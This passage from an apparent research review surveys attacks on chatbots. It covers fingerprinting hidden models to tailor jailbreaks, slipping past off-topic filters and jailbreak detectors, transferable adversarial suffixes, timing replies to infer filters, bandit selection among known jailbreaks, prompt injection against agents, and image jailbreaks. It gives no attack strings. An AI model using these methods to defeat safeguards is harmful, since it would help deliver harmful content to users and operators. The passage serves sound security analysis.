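The last figure is less impressive than it looks because guessing would be right half the time. An attacker can add a newly released model to the database on the day it comes out. A company's privately fine-tuned model is harder to add because the attacker has no labelled copy to question.

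### Tests on newer models

LLMmap did much worse on more recent models when Li, Zhang and Meng tested it in *AdaptPrint* (2026). They used 27 candidate models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and hid twelve of them behind 18 sets of operator instructions. Ten of these sets imitated those of real services, and most of the ten were long. They also tested their own method, AdaptPrint, and ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which estimates how a model's output shifts when its input changes slightly.

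| Method | Harder setting | Easier setting |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% |

In the harder setting, the older methods had reference answers collected under only one general instruction, and all 27 models were candidates. In the easier setting, they also had answers collected under the other instructions, and only the twelve hidden models were candidates. The easier setting is closer to how Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap, so 57.4% is the fairer figure to compare with the original 95.3%. The developers of a competing method reported the 57.4%, but that alone can't explain such a large drop.

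For each chatbot, AdaptPrint has a helper model write a question that suits the chatbot's business, such as one about comparing products for a shopping assistant. The attacker sends the question to the chatbot. Each candidate model then answers the same question and also continues the chatbot's answer from partway through. Finally, the chatbot and all the candidates answer a follow-up question about the first answer. The method scores how closely each candidate's texts match the chatbot's in meaning and wording, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Li and colleagues reason that a long passage of the chatbot's own text affects what a model writes next more than the hidden instructions do, so the attacker has less need to know those instructions.

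The 80.6% accuracy took three starting questions, or six messages to the chatbot, and cost about 4.4 cents on average. With one starting question, or two messages, accuracy was between 56% and 66%.

Filters widened the gap between the methods. A filter that rejects off-topic messages blocked 133 of 144 attempts to ask LLMmap's questions, but only 3 of 54 for AdaptPrint. A separate jailbreak detector flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions and none of AdaptPrint's.

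In the invented example with two equally likely models, an attacker should act on a guess about the model only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. If the guess is 80.6% likely to be right, the matching attack succeeds with probability 0.806 × 60% + 0.194 × 10%, or about 50%, compared with 40% for the all-round attack. If the guess is only 36.6% likely to be right, the all-round attack is the better choice. In practice, a wrong guess may reduce the success rate less than it does in this example if the true model is closely related to the guessed one and fails in similar ways.

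These tests leave out many of the models an attacker is likely to meet. The candidates included no Claude models and, from OpenAI and Google, only small, older or open-weight ones. AdaptPrint can return no name when the best match is too close to the second-best. Requiring a larger lead produces fewer false names but throws out more correct ones.

### Fine-tuned and routed models

Fine-tuning changes how a model answers, sometimes enough to hide which model it was built from. Li and colleagues tested two models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, one for reasoning, code and mathematics and one for medicine, each at six randomness settings. AdaptPrint ranked the original Llama model first in 8 of the 12 cases and among the top five in 11.

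Pasquini and colleagues compared the signatures of five other models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The signature that differed most from the original's belonged to a medical version, which now named OpenAI as its maker. A version whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals differed least. It looked like the original on most questions but lacked the refusals that a jailbreak has to overcome, so an attacker who mistook it for the original would prepare for refusals it doesn't make.

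Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined family resemblance on a larger scale. Like Parikh, Bruckner collected one-word answers to everyday questions, from 165 models in four languages. A model's closest match came from its own family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. One exception was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which Nvidia derived from Llama but which resembled Qwen models more than any Llama. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5's answers were about as close to Qwen3 235B's as one half of a model's answers typically is to the other half. Parikh's separate measurements three months later, in October, point to the same base model.

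An attacker who already suspects a particular model has the easier task of checking one guess. Bruckner's full set of questions had an error rate of 7.3% for this check, and a smaller set of about 120 one-word queries had an error rate of 10.6%. But Bruckner wrote the system instructions and could turn off the models' reasoning, and a shop's customer can do neither. A hundred requests for a random colour would also look odd in a support chat.

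Services that route messages among several models remain largely untested. AdaptPrint assumes that one model answers throughout, and Li and colleagues list routing as a limitation. They expect a question and its follow-up to reach the same model if the router sorts messages by topic. Even then, a service with a fallback model may send the attack itself to a different model.

### Disguising the answers

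Telling a model to give a false name is easy but does little to hide it, since its other answers still identify it. Pasquini and colleagues tried a stronger defence, which scanned each answer for the name of a model or company and for the stock phrases of a refusal. When it found either, it replaced the answer with a fixed sentence declining to answer or with the answer of a model drawn at random from the 42.

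Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model worked better because it supplied misleading evidence, while the fixed sentence only removed evidence. Pasquini and colleagues then took the attacker's role again, replaced the blocked kinds of question with others from their pool, and reported accuracy comparable to that of the original eight. Sets of 30 everyday requests, such as recommending a film or summarising a text, also reached 90% accuracy. An operator can't block requests like these without making the chatbot useless.

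The defence also makes the chatbot less useful to ordinary users. A customer who asks an innocent question about a technology company may get a refusal because the answer contains the company's name. When the model declines a request, the user no longer sees its explanation. Extending the block to public controversies would stop the chatbot from answering simple questions about climate change. The random model might also comply with a harmful request that the first model had refused.

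Kurian and colleagues disguised every answer, rather than blocking some, by having a second model, chosen at random, reword each reply before the user saw it. LLMmap identified the nine models in 90% to 100% of attempts without the rewording and in 5% to 45% with it, depending on the model. The reworded answers scored about 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the originals. This suggests that the general sense survived, but a reply with one wrong dose or date could score just as high. The operator also has to pay for a second model call on every message.

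LLMmap had learned from undisguised answers, so this test provides little evidence about an attacker who trains on reworded ones. Evidence from another setting suggests that retraining would help a great deal. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify the models behind AI agents from their clicks and timing on web pages. Instructing the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure cut the classifier's score on a shopping task from 0.917 to 0.443, where 1 is perfect. Retraining it on agents that followed the procedure raised the score to 0.955.

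### Rotating the model

An operator could go further and choose the model at random for every message. The two experiments with randomly chosen models came close to this, but in both, one main model still handled every request. Neither experiment measured whether jailbreaks became less successful.

Like random routing, rotation removes the benefit of identifying the model, but only if the operator draws a model again for each message. If one model handles a whole conversation, the attacker can identify it in the first few messages and attack it in the same conversation. Changing models with every message could make the chatbot's tone and quality uneven for other users.

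Rotation can also expose a weak model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 5% of the time on model 1 and 60% of the time on model 2, and that tries are independent. Against model 1 alone, ten tries succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If the operator alternates between the two models at random, each try succeeds 32.5% of the time on average, and ten tries give

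$$1-(1-0.325)^{10}\approx 98\%$$

The operator would have done far better to run model 1 and announce it. Rotating models makes sense only if they resist attacks about equally well and have different weaknesses.

### Secrecy as a defence

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything but the key. Too many people know a system's design for it to stay secret, and replacing the design is slow and expensive, while a new key takes moments to make. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to most kinds of system.

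By this standard, a model's name is a poor secret. Identifying one of 27 equally likely models takes log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of information, while a modern encryption key usually has at least 128. The name can also leak, as it did for Composer 2, and the operator can't replace a model as easily as a key. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generated text carries small numerical traces of the software and hardware that produced it, so the text may reveal those as well as the model.

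Researchers who test jailbreak defences have adopted a similar rule. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) requires that a defence be tested against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, a requirement taken from work on adversarial examples.

The survey *LLM Security* (2025) suggests that hiding details of a system might make attacks harder, even though a learning algorithm will not stay secret. Li and colleagues say that providers' reasons for not naming their models include reducing exposure to model-specific attacks and keeping the freedom to upgrade and customise the models. An attacker who has to identify the model first must send extra messages, and each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

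The value of hiding the model's name depends mainly on how freely strangers can talk to the chatbot. If anyone can send it six ordinary messages, AdaptPrint's results suggest that secrecy adds only a few cents and a few minutes to an attack, at least for the models tested. Secrecy should help more when users need a verified account, get only a few messages, or receive answers too short to show much style. It also prevents honest outsiders from knowing which published safety tests apply to the chatbot or whether its operator is breaking a model's licence. An operator may have good reasons to keep the name private, but it should choose its filters and its model as if attackers knew the name.

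### Attackers who cannot ask questions

LLMmap's method is active, meaning the attacker chooses the questions and reads the answers. A no-box attacker can do neither. For example, an author who hides an instruction in a paper sees the review, if at all, only after the attack has run. The review might help identify the model, but only for the author's next submission.

Some attackers can't ask the model questions but can watch it work. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a website to record what visiting AI agents did, and trained a classifier to identify which of 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, was driving each one. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. A site owner could identify the model partway through a long visit and tailor later pages to it. A classifier trained on agents using one browser-control program did little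 better than chance on agents using another, and recognising models outside the training set was unreliable.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used the idea against attackers. They built decoy services that require an AI agent to write some text, such as a record of a change it wants to make, before it receives what look like valuable credentials. From what the agents wrote and declared, they identified the right model among 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing.

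Someone who can observe a chatbot's network traffic can identify its model even when the traffic is encrypted, because packet sizes and timing vary from model to model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy for this method, falling to 69.5% when the application rewords its prompts. Unlike all these observers, a no-box attacker receives no signal from the target before acting.

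## Attack text optimised on open models and sent to closed chatbots

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can still develop attack text on open-weight models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that text developed entirely on small open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Later experiments support a much narrower claim than the belief this result led to, which was that such text would work on almost any model, including ones whose weights are secret.

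### The original experiment

The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a short string of text after it, usually close to gibberish. A program searches for the string by trial and error, using the source models' weights to decide which changes to try. It scores each candidate by how likely the model is to open its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on and help. If $m$ stands for a source model, $q$ for a harmful request and $a$ for the added text, the program looks for the $a$ that maximises

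$$\sum_m\sum_q \log p_m(\text{agreeing opening}\mid q,a)$$

The sum over requests is meant to produce a universal attack, one text that works for many requests with little or no change. The sum over models is meant to help that text transfer, for the same reason an image is built against several classifiers at once. This would be attack c in the earlier invented example, with the source models standing in for the models the chatbot might run.

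Zou and colleagues optimised three attack texts using 25 harmful requests. They developed two on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and the third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the texts on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
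| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One text, made on four open models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three texts joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of four texts succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three short texts, or the long text made by joining them, worked. The PaLM 2 column also uses a looser standard than the others, because the experimenters generated eight answers to each message and counted a success if any was harmful.

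Later papers quote different figures for this experiment partly because they take them from different rows. The paper itself also gives inconsistent figures, with 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in its prose but "up to 84%" for the two in its introduction. The figures for a single text apply to an attacker who can send only one message, and those for any of four texts apply to one who can send up to four.

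These results give a rough estimate of how much knowing the model helps. Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to run any of the five models, and that the attacker can send either the single short text or the long joined one. An attacker who doesn't know the model does slightly better with the long text, which succeeds 31.6% of the time on average. An attacker who knows the model would send the long text to GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant 1 and the short one to the other three, and would succeed 37.0% of the time. Knowing the model therefore raises the success rate by about five percentage points. Trying all four texts helps more, raising the average to 49.9%. Knowing the model then adds nothing, because an informed attacker would try the same four texts.

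### Were the targets really unfamiliar?

Zou and colleagues found the attack texts without using the targets' weights or any feedback from the targets. But the developers of Vicuna, one of the source models, had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was partly an imitation of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its imitation, and suggest that this may explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5.

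Imitation can't explain everything, since the text made on four models also worked on Claude Instant 1 for 37.6% of requests. The better of the two texts made on Vicuna alone worked for only 2.6%. Adding Guanaco to the source models seems to have helped a great deal there, but not on GPT-4, where the better Vicuna text worked for 34.5% of requests and the text made on all four worked for 29.1%.

A model is held out if the attacker has not used it at all to develop or select the attack. The targets were held out for the text made on all four models, because the experimenters chose that text by its score on the source models. For Vicuna, the experimenters chose the better of two texts for each target, which uses information about the target, so the targets were not held out.

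The search could also go on too long. In one run, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the score on the source models kept improving, because the text was becoming too specialised to the source models. An attacker who could query the target would notice the decline and go back to an earlier version, but a no-box attacker could not detect it.

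Feedback also helped when the texts failed on GPT-3.5. One of the experimenters spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request and got nearly all of them to work, but the attack was then no longer automatic or no-box.

### The same attack on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models as targets. They used the same search method and three sets of source models, and made three attack texts from each set. They measured how much each text raised the share of harmful answers over the plain request, and counted any decrease as zero. They tested the texts on the same 25 requests used to develop them, which should have favoured the attack.

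The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β (7B means seven billion weights). The attack texts transferred to some of the other models, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but not consistently.

Meade and colleagues then used six of the more resistant models as sources, alone and in pairs. The texts still didn't transfer reliably, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Many barely worked on the model they were made for. Texts made on Llama-2-13B raised that model's share of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points.

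If a text hardly works on its source model, its failure elsewhere isn't good evidence about transfer. Better search methods have since appeared. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a method that succeeds on 90.2% of requests on Llama-2-7B, and *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one that succeeds on 100% on the same model. These methods have an easier task because they can make a separate text for each request, while Meade and colleagues needed one text for 25 requests. Still, some of the zeros probably reflect a weak search. Meade and colleagues claim only that the method they used seldom finds transferable texts, not that none exist.

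The two papers also differ in whether they report the best text or the average. Zou and colleagues reported that a text made on Llama-2-7B worked on that model for 88% of the requests used to develop it. When Meade and colleagues made three such texts, the best worked on 84.6%, but the average was only 50.0%. An attacker can find the best text by testing all three on a downloaded model, but not on an unknown chatbot they can't query, so the average is the fairer figure for transfer to that chatbot.

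### The role of safety training

The models that resisted best in these tests had been trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. The more vulnerable models had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example answers.

Meade and colleagues took the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and fine-tuned it on several sets of example answers. Some of the resulting models looked almost as safe as Meta's chat version when given plain harmful requests. One gave harmful answers to 0.20% of requests on average across five benchmarks, compared with 0.00% for Meta's. But the search for attack text broke these models in far fewer steps than Meta's version, and attack text optimised on other models worked on some of them much more often.

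All these models started from the same base, which makes the comparison fairer, but they differed in the amount of safety training as well as the kind. One of the fine-tuned models saw only 2,000 safety examples, and Meta almost certainly put much more work into its own version. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount.

GPT-3.5 is also an exception to the pattern. OpenAI had trained it with preference optimisation, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it. They found little transfer to GPT-4. This fits the suspicion that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna resembles ChatGPT. For an outsider, a chatbot's firm refusal of a plain request is a poor guide to how well it would resist this kind of attack.

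### Attacks developed through a chatbot's replies

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested named chatbots and learned from their responses. They began with 85 published jailbreaks, many written for ChatGPT, and replaced any mention of ChatGPT with the name of the chatbot they were testing. The prompts worked on OpenAI's chatbots but were largely ineffective on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

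Microsoft had confirmed in March 2023 that Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4, so the failure there is unlikely to be due to an unfamiliar model. Deng and colleagues suspected additional defences and looked for them by timing the replies. A blocked answer should take as long as a complete one if a filter checks it only after the model has finished writing, but it can end sooner if the filter checks it during writing. They inferred from such differences that Bard and Bing Chat checked their answers for forbidden keywords while generating them. They describe this as an approximation of the real design.

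Researchers trained a language model to write new jailbreaks and tested 850 of them on five chatbots. On average, 21.58% of queries using the new jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 7.33% for existing prompts. The new jailbreaks' success rate was 14.51% on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat.

These attackers knew every chatbot's name and could send it as many messages as its operator allowed. The chatbots' behaviour shaped the attack, so they were not held-out targets, and the improvement over the published prompts can't be attributed to knowing the models' names. Much of what Deng and colleagues learned was about the filters, and an attacker could have used their method of timing replies on an anonymous chatbot.

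All this querying risked account suspension, a risk that a no-box attacker avoids. Deng and colleagues left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their first experiment partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspensions.

### Transfer to newer closed models

By 2026 the search methods had improved. Zou and colleagues' method works most easily when all the source models split text into tokens the same way. Nurlanov and colleagues avoided this restriction by using only the probabilities that each model assigns to possible next words, so they could combine models from different developers. They tried up to 20 texts per request and counted a success if any worked.

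| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The paper's headline results of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% are the best figure for each target, and no single set of source models achieved all three. An attacker would have to know both the target and these test results to choose the right set each time, so the targets were not fully held out. If the three targets are equally likely, knowing the model again adds only a few points to the average, which rises from 48.8% for an attacker who always uses Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen to 52.0% for one who picks the best set for each target.

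Even that small difference is uncertain. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a test of 41 requests, so the rise on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0% would be only four requests. The two GPT models also date from November 2023, so these rates are poor estimates for a chatbot running a current model.

In other recent work, the number of attack texts allowed per request matters at least as much. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on attack texts made on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The generator succeeded on 99% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently with 100 texts per request. The older method AmpleGCG-Plus reached 22% on GPT-4o with the same allowance, and its results there depended heavily on which source models were used to train it.

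*JailBound* (2026) tested more recent targets. It used prompts from one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and compared two ways of selecting them, High-Value and Safety-Sensitivity.

| Target | High-Value | Safety-Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
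| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% | 47.5% |

The table lists transfer rates, which researchers often calculate only over prompts that already worked on the source model, so these rates may not be comparable with the success rates in other papers. The prompts transferred to Gemini 3 Pro nearly three times as often as to Claude Opus 4.5. They also transferred more often to Gemini 3 Pro than to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models were not always harder to attack.

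Knowing which of these models a chatbot runs would give attackers a much better idea of their chance of success. But it wouldn't help them choose between the two kinds of prompt, because Safety-Sensitivity did better on every model in the table. *JailBound* suggests that the most aggressively optimised prompts may be fitted too closely to the source model, much as Zou and colleagues found when their search ran too long.

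Attacks may also transfer better to weaker models than to stronger ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used a program to evolve simulated conversations that led up to a harmful request, and graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Conversations developed on an open model with 20 billion weights drew a grade 5 answer from an 8-billion-weight model 24.0% of the time, as did those developed on an open model with 70 billion. Conversations developed on the other models drew a grade 5 answer from a 120-billion-weight model only 2.0% to 4.0% of the time.

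### Prompt injection and the choice of source model

Experiments on prompt injection suggest that attack text optimised on a small open model can fail against a closed one. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for its user, such as emails and calendar entries. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending a particular email. Text optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded on that model 24.1% of the time but did not transfer to GPT-5.

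When the attackers could query GPT-5 directly and revise their text according to its replies, about 5% of attacks succeeded. That rate is low, so the attacks failed to transfer partly because GPT-5 was hard to attack even with direct access. The task was also stricter than a typical jailbreak, since the agent had to use the right tool with the right details.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) used a frontier model instead, training a small language model to write prompt injections against it. The experimenters then tried this attacker on six other models that weren't used in training. On all six, it succeeded on the first attempt more often than a set of fixed attacks did. One reason the paper gives for wanting an attacker that transfers is that "we may not know which LLM is used" in an application.

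The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the better result to the choice of practice model alone. But an attacker who doesn't know the target can also pay for access to a leading closed model and practise on that. The closed model may resemble the target more closely than a small open model does.

### Learning which known jailbreak to use

So many jailbreaks are now public that an attacker may not need to invent one. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, studied how someone without expertise could choose among 70 known techniques. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best-paying slot machine in a row without wasting too many coins on the others. Their program tries one jailbreak on each of about 9,000 practice requests and adjusts how often it chooses that jailbreak based on whether it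 worked. The attacker then uses the learned preferences to choose jailbreaks for new requests.

The attacker can also practise on a different model, which Shukla and colleagues call a proxy. After practising on the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, the program succeeded on 87% of requests against the 27-billion-weight version. Practising on the target itself added only two percentage points. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was just as good a proxy, with 88%. For this target, guessing the wrong model family would barely have reduced the attacker's success rate.

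OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models were different. One of the strongest jailbreaks overall succeeded on only 6% of requests against gpt-oss-20b, while one version of the program reached 49% after practising on that model. An attacker who knew the model, or could learn from its replies, would have done more than 40 percentage points better than one who relied on what usually works.

Shukla and colleagues also ran a small test on a closed model, xAI's Grok, and the program succeeded on 21% of requests. They knew the target was Grok, but they had trained the program using only preferences from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

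That 21% is hard to interpret because there is no matching figure for plain requests to Grok. Without any jailbreak, the 15 open models in the study gave harmful answers to about 44% of the benchmark's requests on average, so some of the successes on Grok may not be due to the jailbreaks. The rate also varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day, and Shukla and colleagues call the test preliminary. The result is evidence that the attack can sometimes work on a closed model, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often it does.

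### Hidden filters and patches

Filters make nearly all the results on closed models harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to screen messages before they reached the model, while the programming interface did not, so the same text could fail on the website and succeed through the programming interface. Shukla and colleagues warn that undisclosed input filters make it difficult to judge the model itself. Zhou and colleagues note in their survey of hosted models that the service's interface enforces content policies and is also the customer's only view of what the provider is running.

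A filter can make a model look more resistant than it is. Text that a filter blocks on one chatbot may work on another that uses the same model without that filter. An operator who builds on a model through the programming interface may not get the filters that protect the developer's own chatbot, and may add others. Nurlanov and colleagues evaluated only one filter that an operator might add, a simple one in front of an open model, so their success rates on closed models may not hold for a chatbot with added filters or moderation services.

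Developers can also change a closed model after a paper appears. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues gave such changes as one reason for focusing on open models. If an old text fails on a closed model, the developer may have blocked that text without fixing the weakness behind it.

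Optimised gibberish is also easy to recognise. Nurlanov and colleagues tested a simple filter in front of Llama 2 that rejects messages to which a language model assigns very low probability. At a setting strict enough to reject 5% of real users' messages, their own method still succeeded on 38% of requests, while the method from the 2023 experiment succeeded on 14%. An operator can put this filter in front of any model, so an attacker who doesn't know the model can still expect one and prepare text that looks more natural.

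## Image attacks that fail on other models

Many chatbots run on vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can also put a jailbreak in an image. In 2024 two groups separately tested whether jailbreak images made for one model work on others, and found almost no transfer. There had been good reason to expect it, because altered photographs often fool several classifiers and text optimised on open models had worked on some closed chatbots. Pictures do look like the easier route for an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can adjust every pixel slightly to make a compliant answer more likely, whereas text changes only by whole tokens.

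### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models, including 18 that they built themselves. In these models, which are called adapter-based, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model reads the result together with the user's text.

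The experimenters attacked 30 models one at a time. For each attack, they adjusted a single image until the model under attack, called the source model, was likely to give harmful answers to a set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the answers were. Every attack worked on its source model, usually within 500 rounds of adjustment, but had little or no effect on any other model. This was true even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training.

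They also made three images, each against a group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on new requests, and took about as many rounds to make as an image for one model. None worked on a model outside its group. If a chatbot runs one of eight models that an attacker can download, one image may cover all eight, and finding out which one it runs adds almost nothing. If the chatbot runs a model that the image wasn't made against, the image is close to useless. This rules out closed models, because making the image requires the weights.

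Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, among four models that started from identical parts and differed only in their training data. An image made on the model with the least data raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Further training also weakened the attack. They made an image on a model after one pass through its training data. After three passes, the same image raised that model's score only from about 30% to about 40%.

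Attacking several close relatives of the target at once worked much better. With eight relatives, the image came close to the maximum score on nearly every target. The exception was a model whose projector had been trained alone before being trained together with the language model. The other models had skipped that first stage. No image transferred to this model, even though it had started from the same parts as the others, which suggests that the projector matters a great deal.

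Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

### A model that reads images as tokens

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested a different design, the early-fusion model, which converts each image into tokens and learns from images and text together from the start. Their source model was Chameleon-7B. Converting an image to tokens involves rounding, which blocks the usual calculation of how each pixel affects the answer, so the researchers trained a small network, called a shortcut, to imitate the conversion without the rounding.

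Their best image jailbroke Chameleon-7B on 72.5% of 80 requests that they had not used to make it, compared with 2.5% without an attack. They then tried images and optimised text developed on Chameleon-7B on two other models.

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text made with 1 practice request | 2.5% | 21.3% |
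| Text made with 10 practice requests | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Text made with 20 practice requests | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Some of these failures are weak evidence that image attacks don't transfer. The 72.5% came from one of two versions of the shortcut. In a test with a separate image for each request, the success rate of images made with that version fell from 70.0% to 0% on Chameleon-7B once the experimenters removed the shortcut. An image that fails on the normal version of its source model is unlikely to work on another model. Images made with the second version still succeeded 47.5% of the time without the shortcut, so their failure to transfer is stronger evidence. Chameleon-30B was also a hard target for any attack, since it refused 98.8% of plain requests and also resisted the text.

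The results on LLaVA-1.6 are the most informative. The images got the model to comply with only one more request out of 80 than it did with no attack, while the best text added 26. Text did not always help, though. The text made with 20 practice requests did slightly worse than no attack.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks on its representations generally do not unless the two models' representations are aligned. Representations are the lists of numbers a network computes from its input and then uses to compute its output. Models of a given kind all accept the same inputs, but each develops its own representations. Gupta and colleagues treat an image attack on an adapter-based model as closer to an attack on the representation,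 which would explain why it fails on other models.

They prove the distinction for a very simple network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of input $x$, a list of $H$ numbers, and let $w$ be the weights that turn the list into a single output:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Now build a second network that computes the same function in a different way. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, meaning a transformation that another matrix can undo, and set

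$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

The two changes cancel, so the outputs are always equal:

$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Both networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+d$, both outputs change in the same way, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a list of numbers $\delta$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output changes by

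$$\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

These are equal only if $w\cdot(Q\delta)=w\cdot\delta$, which is false for most choices of $Q$. For example, the representation might have two numbers, with the first network outputting the first number. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, the second network keeps the same information in its second number and outputs that. Adding 1 to the first number in both representations then raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

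To calculate how much of the harm transfers on average, Gupta and colleagues assume that $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged. If the attacker may add a list of length at most $\varepsilon$, the most harmful choice points in the same direction as $w$, so $\delta=\varepsilon w/\lVert w\rVert$. The harm to the first network is then $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, and the harm to the second is $\varepsilon\,w\cdot(Qw)/\lVert w\rVert$. Dividing the second by the first gives the transfer ratio:

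$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}=\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means full transfer, and a negative ratio means the attack moves the second network's output in the wrong direction.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qw$ points in a random direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random list of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/H$, and a typical coordinate has a size of around $1/\sqrt{H}$. The precise average size is, for large $H$,

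$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested have representations of 4,096 numbers. For $H=4{,}096$ the average size of the ratio is about 1.2%, and half the time the ratio is negative. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with $H$, but the average falls only with the square root. What falls exponentially is the chance of a large ratio:

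$$\Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2e^{-(H-1)t^{2}/2}$$

With 4,096 numbers, the chance that even a tenth of the harm transfers, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

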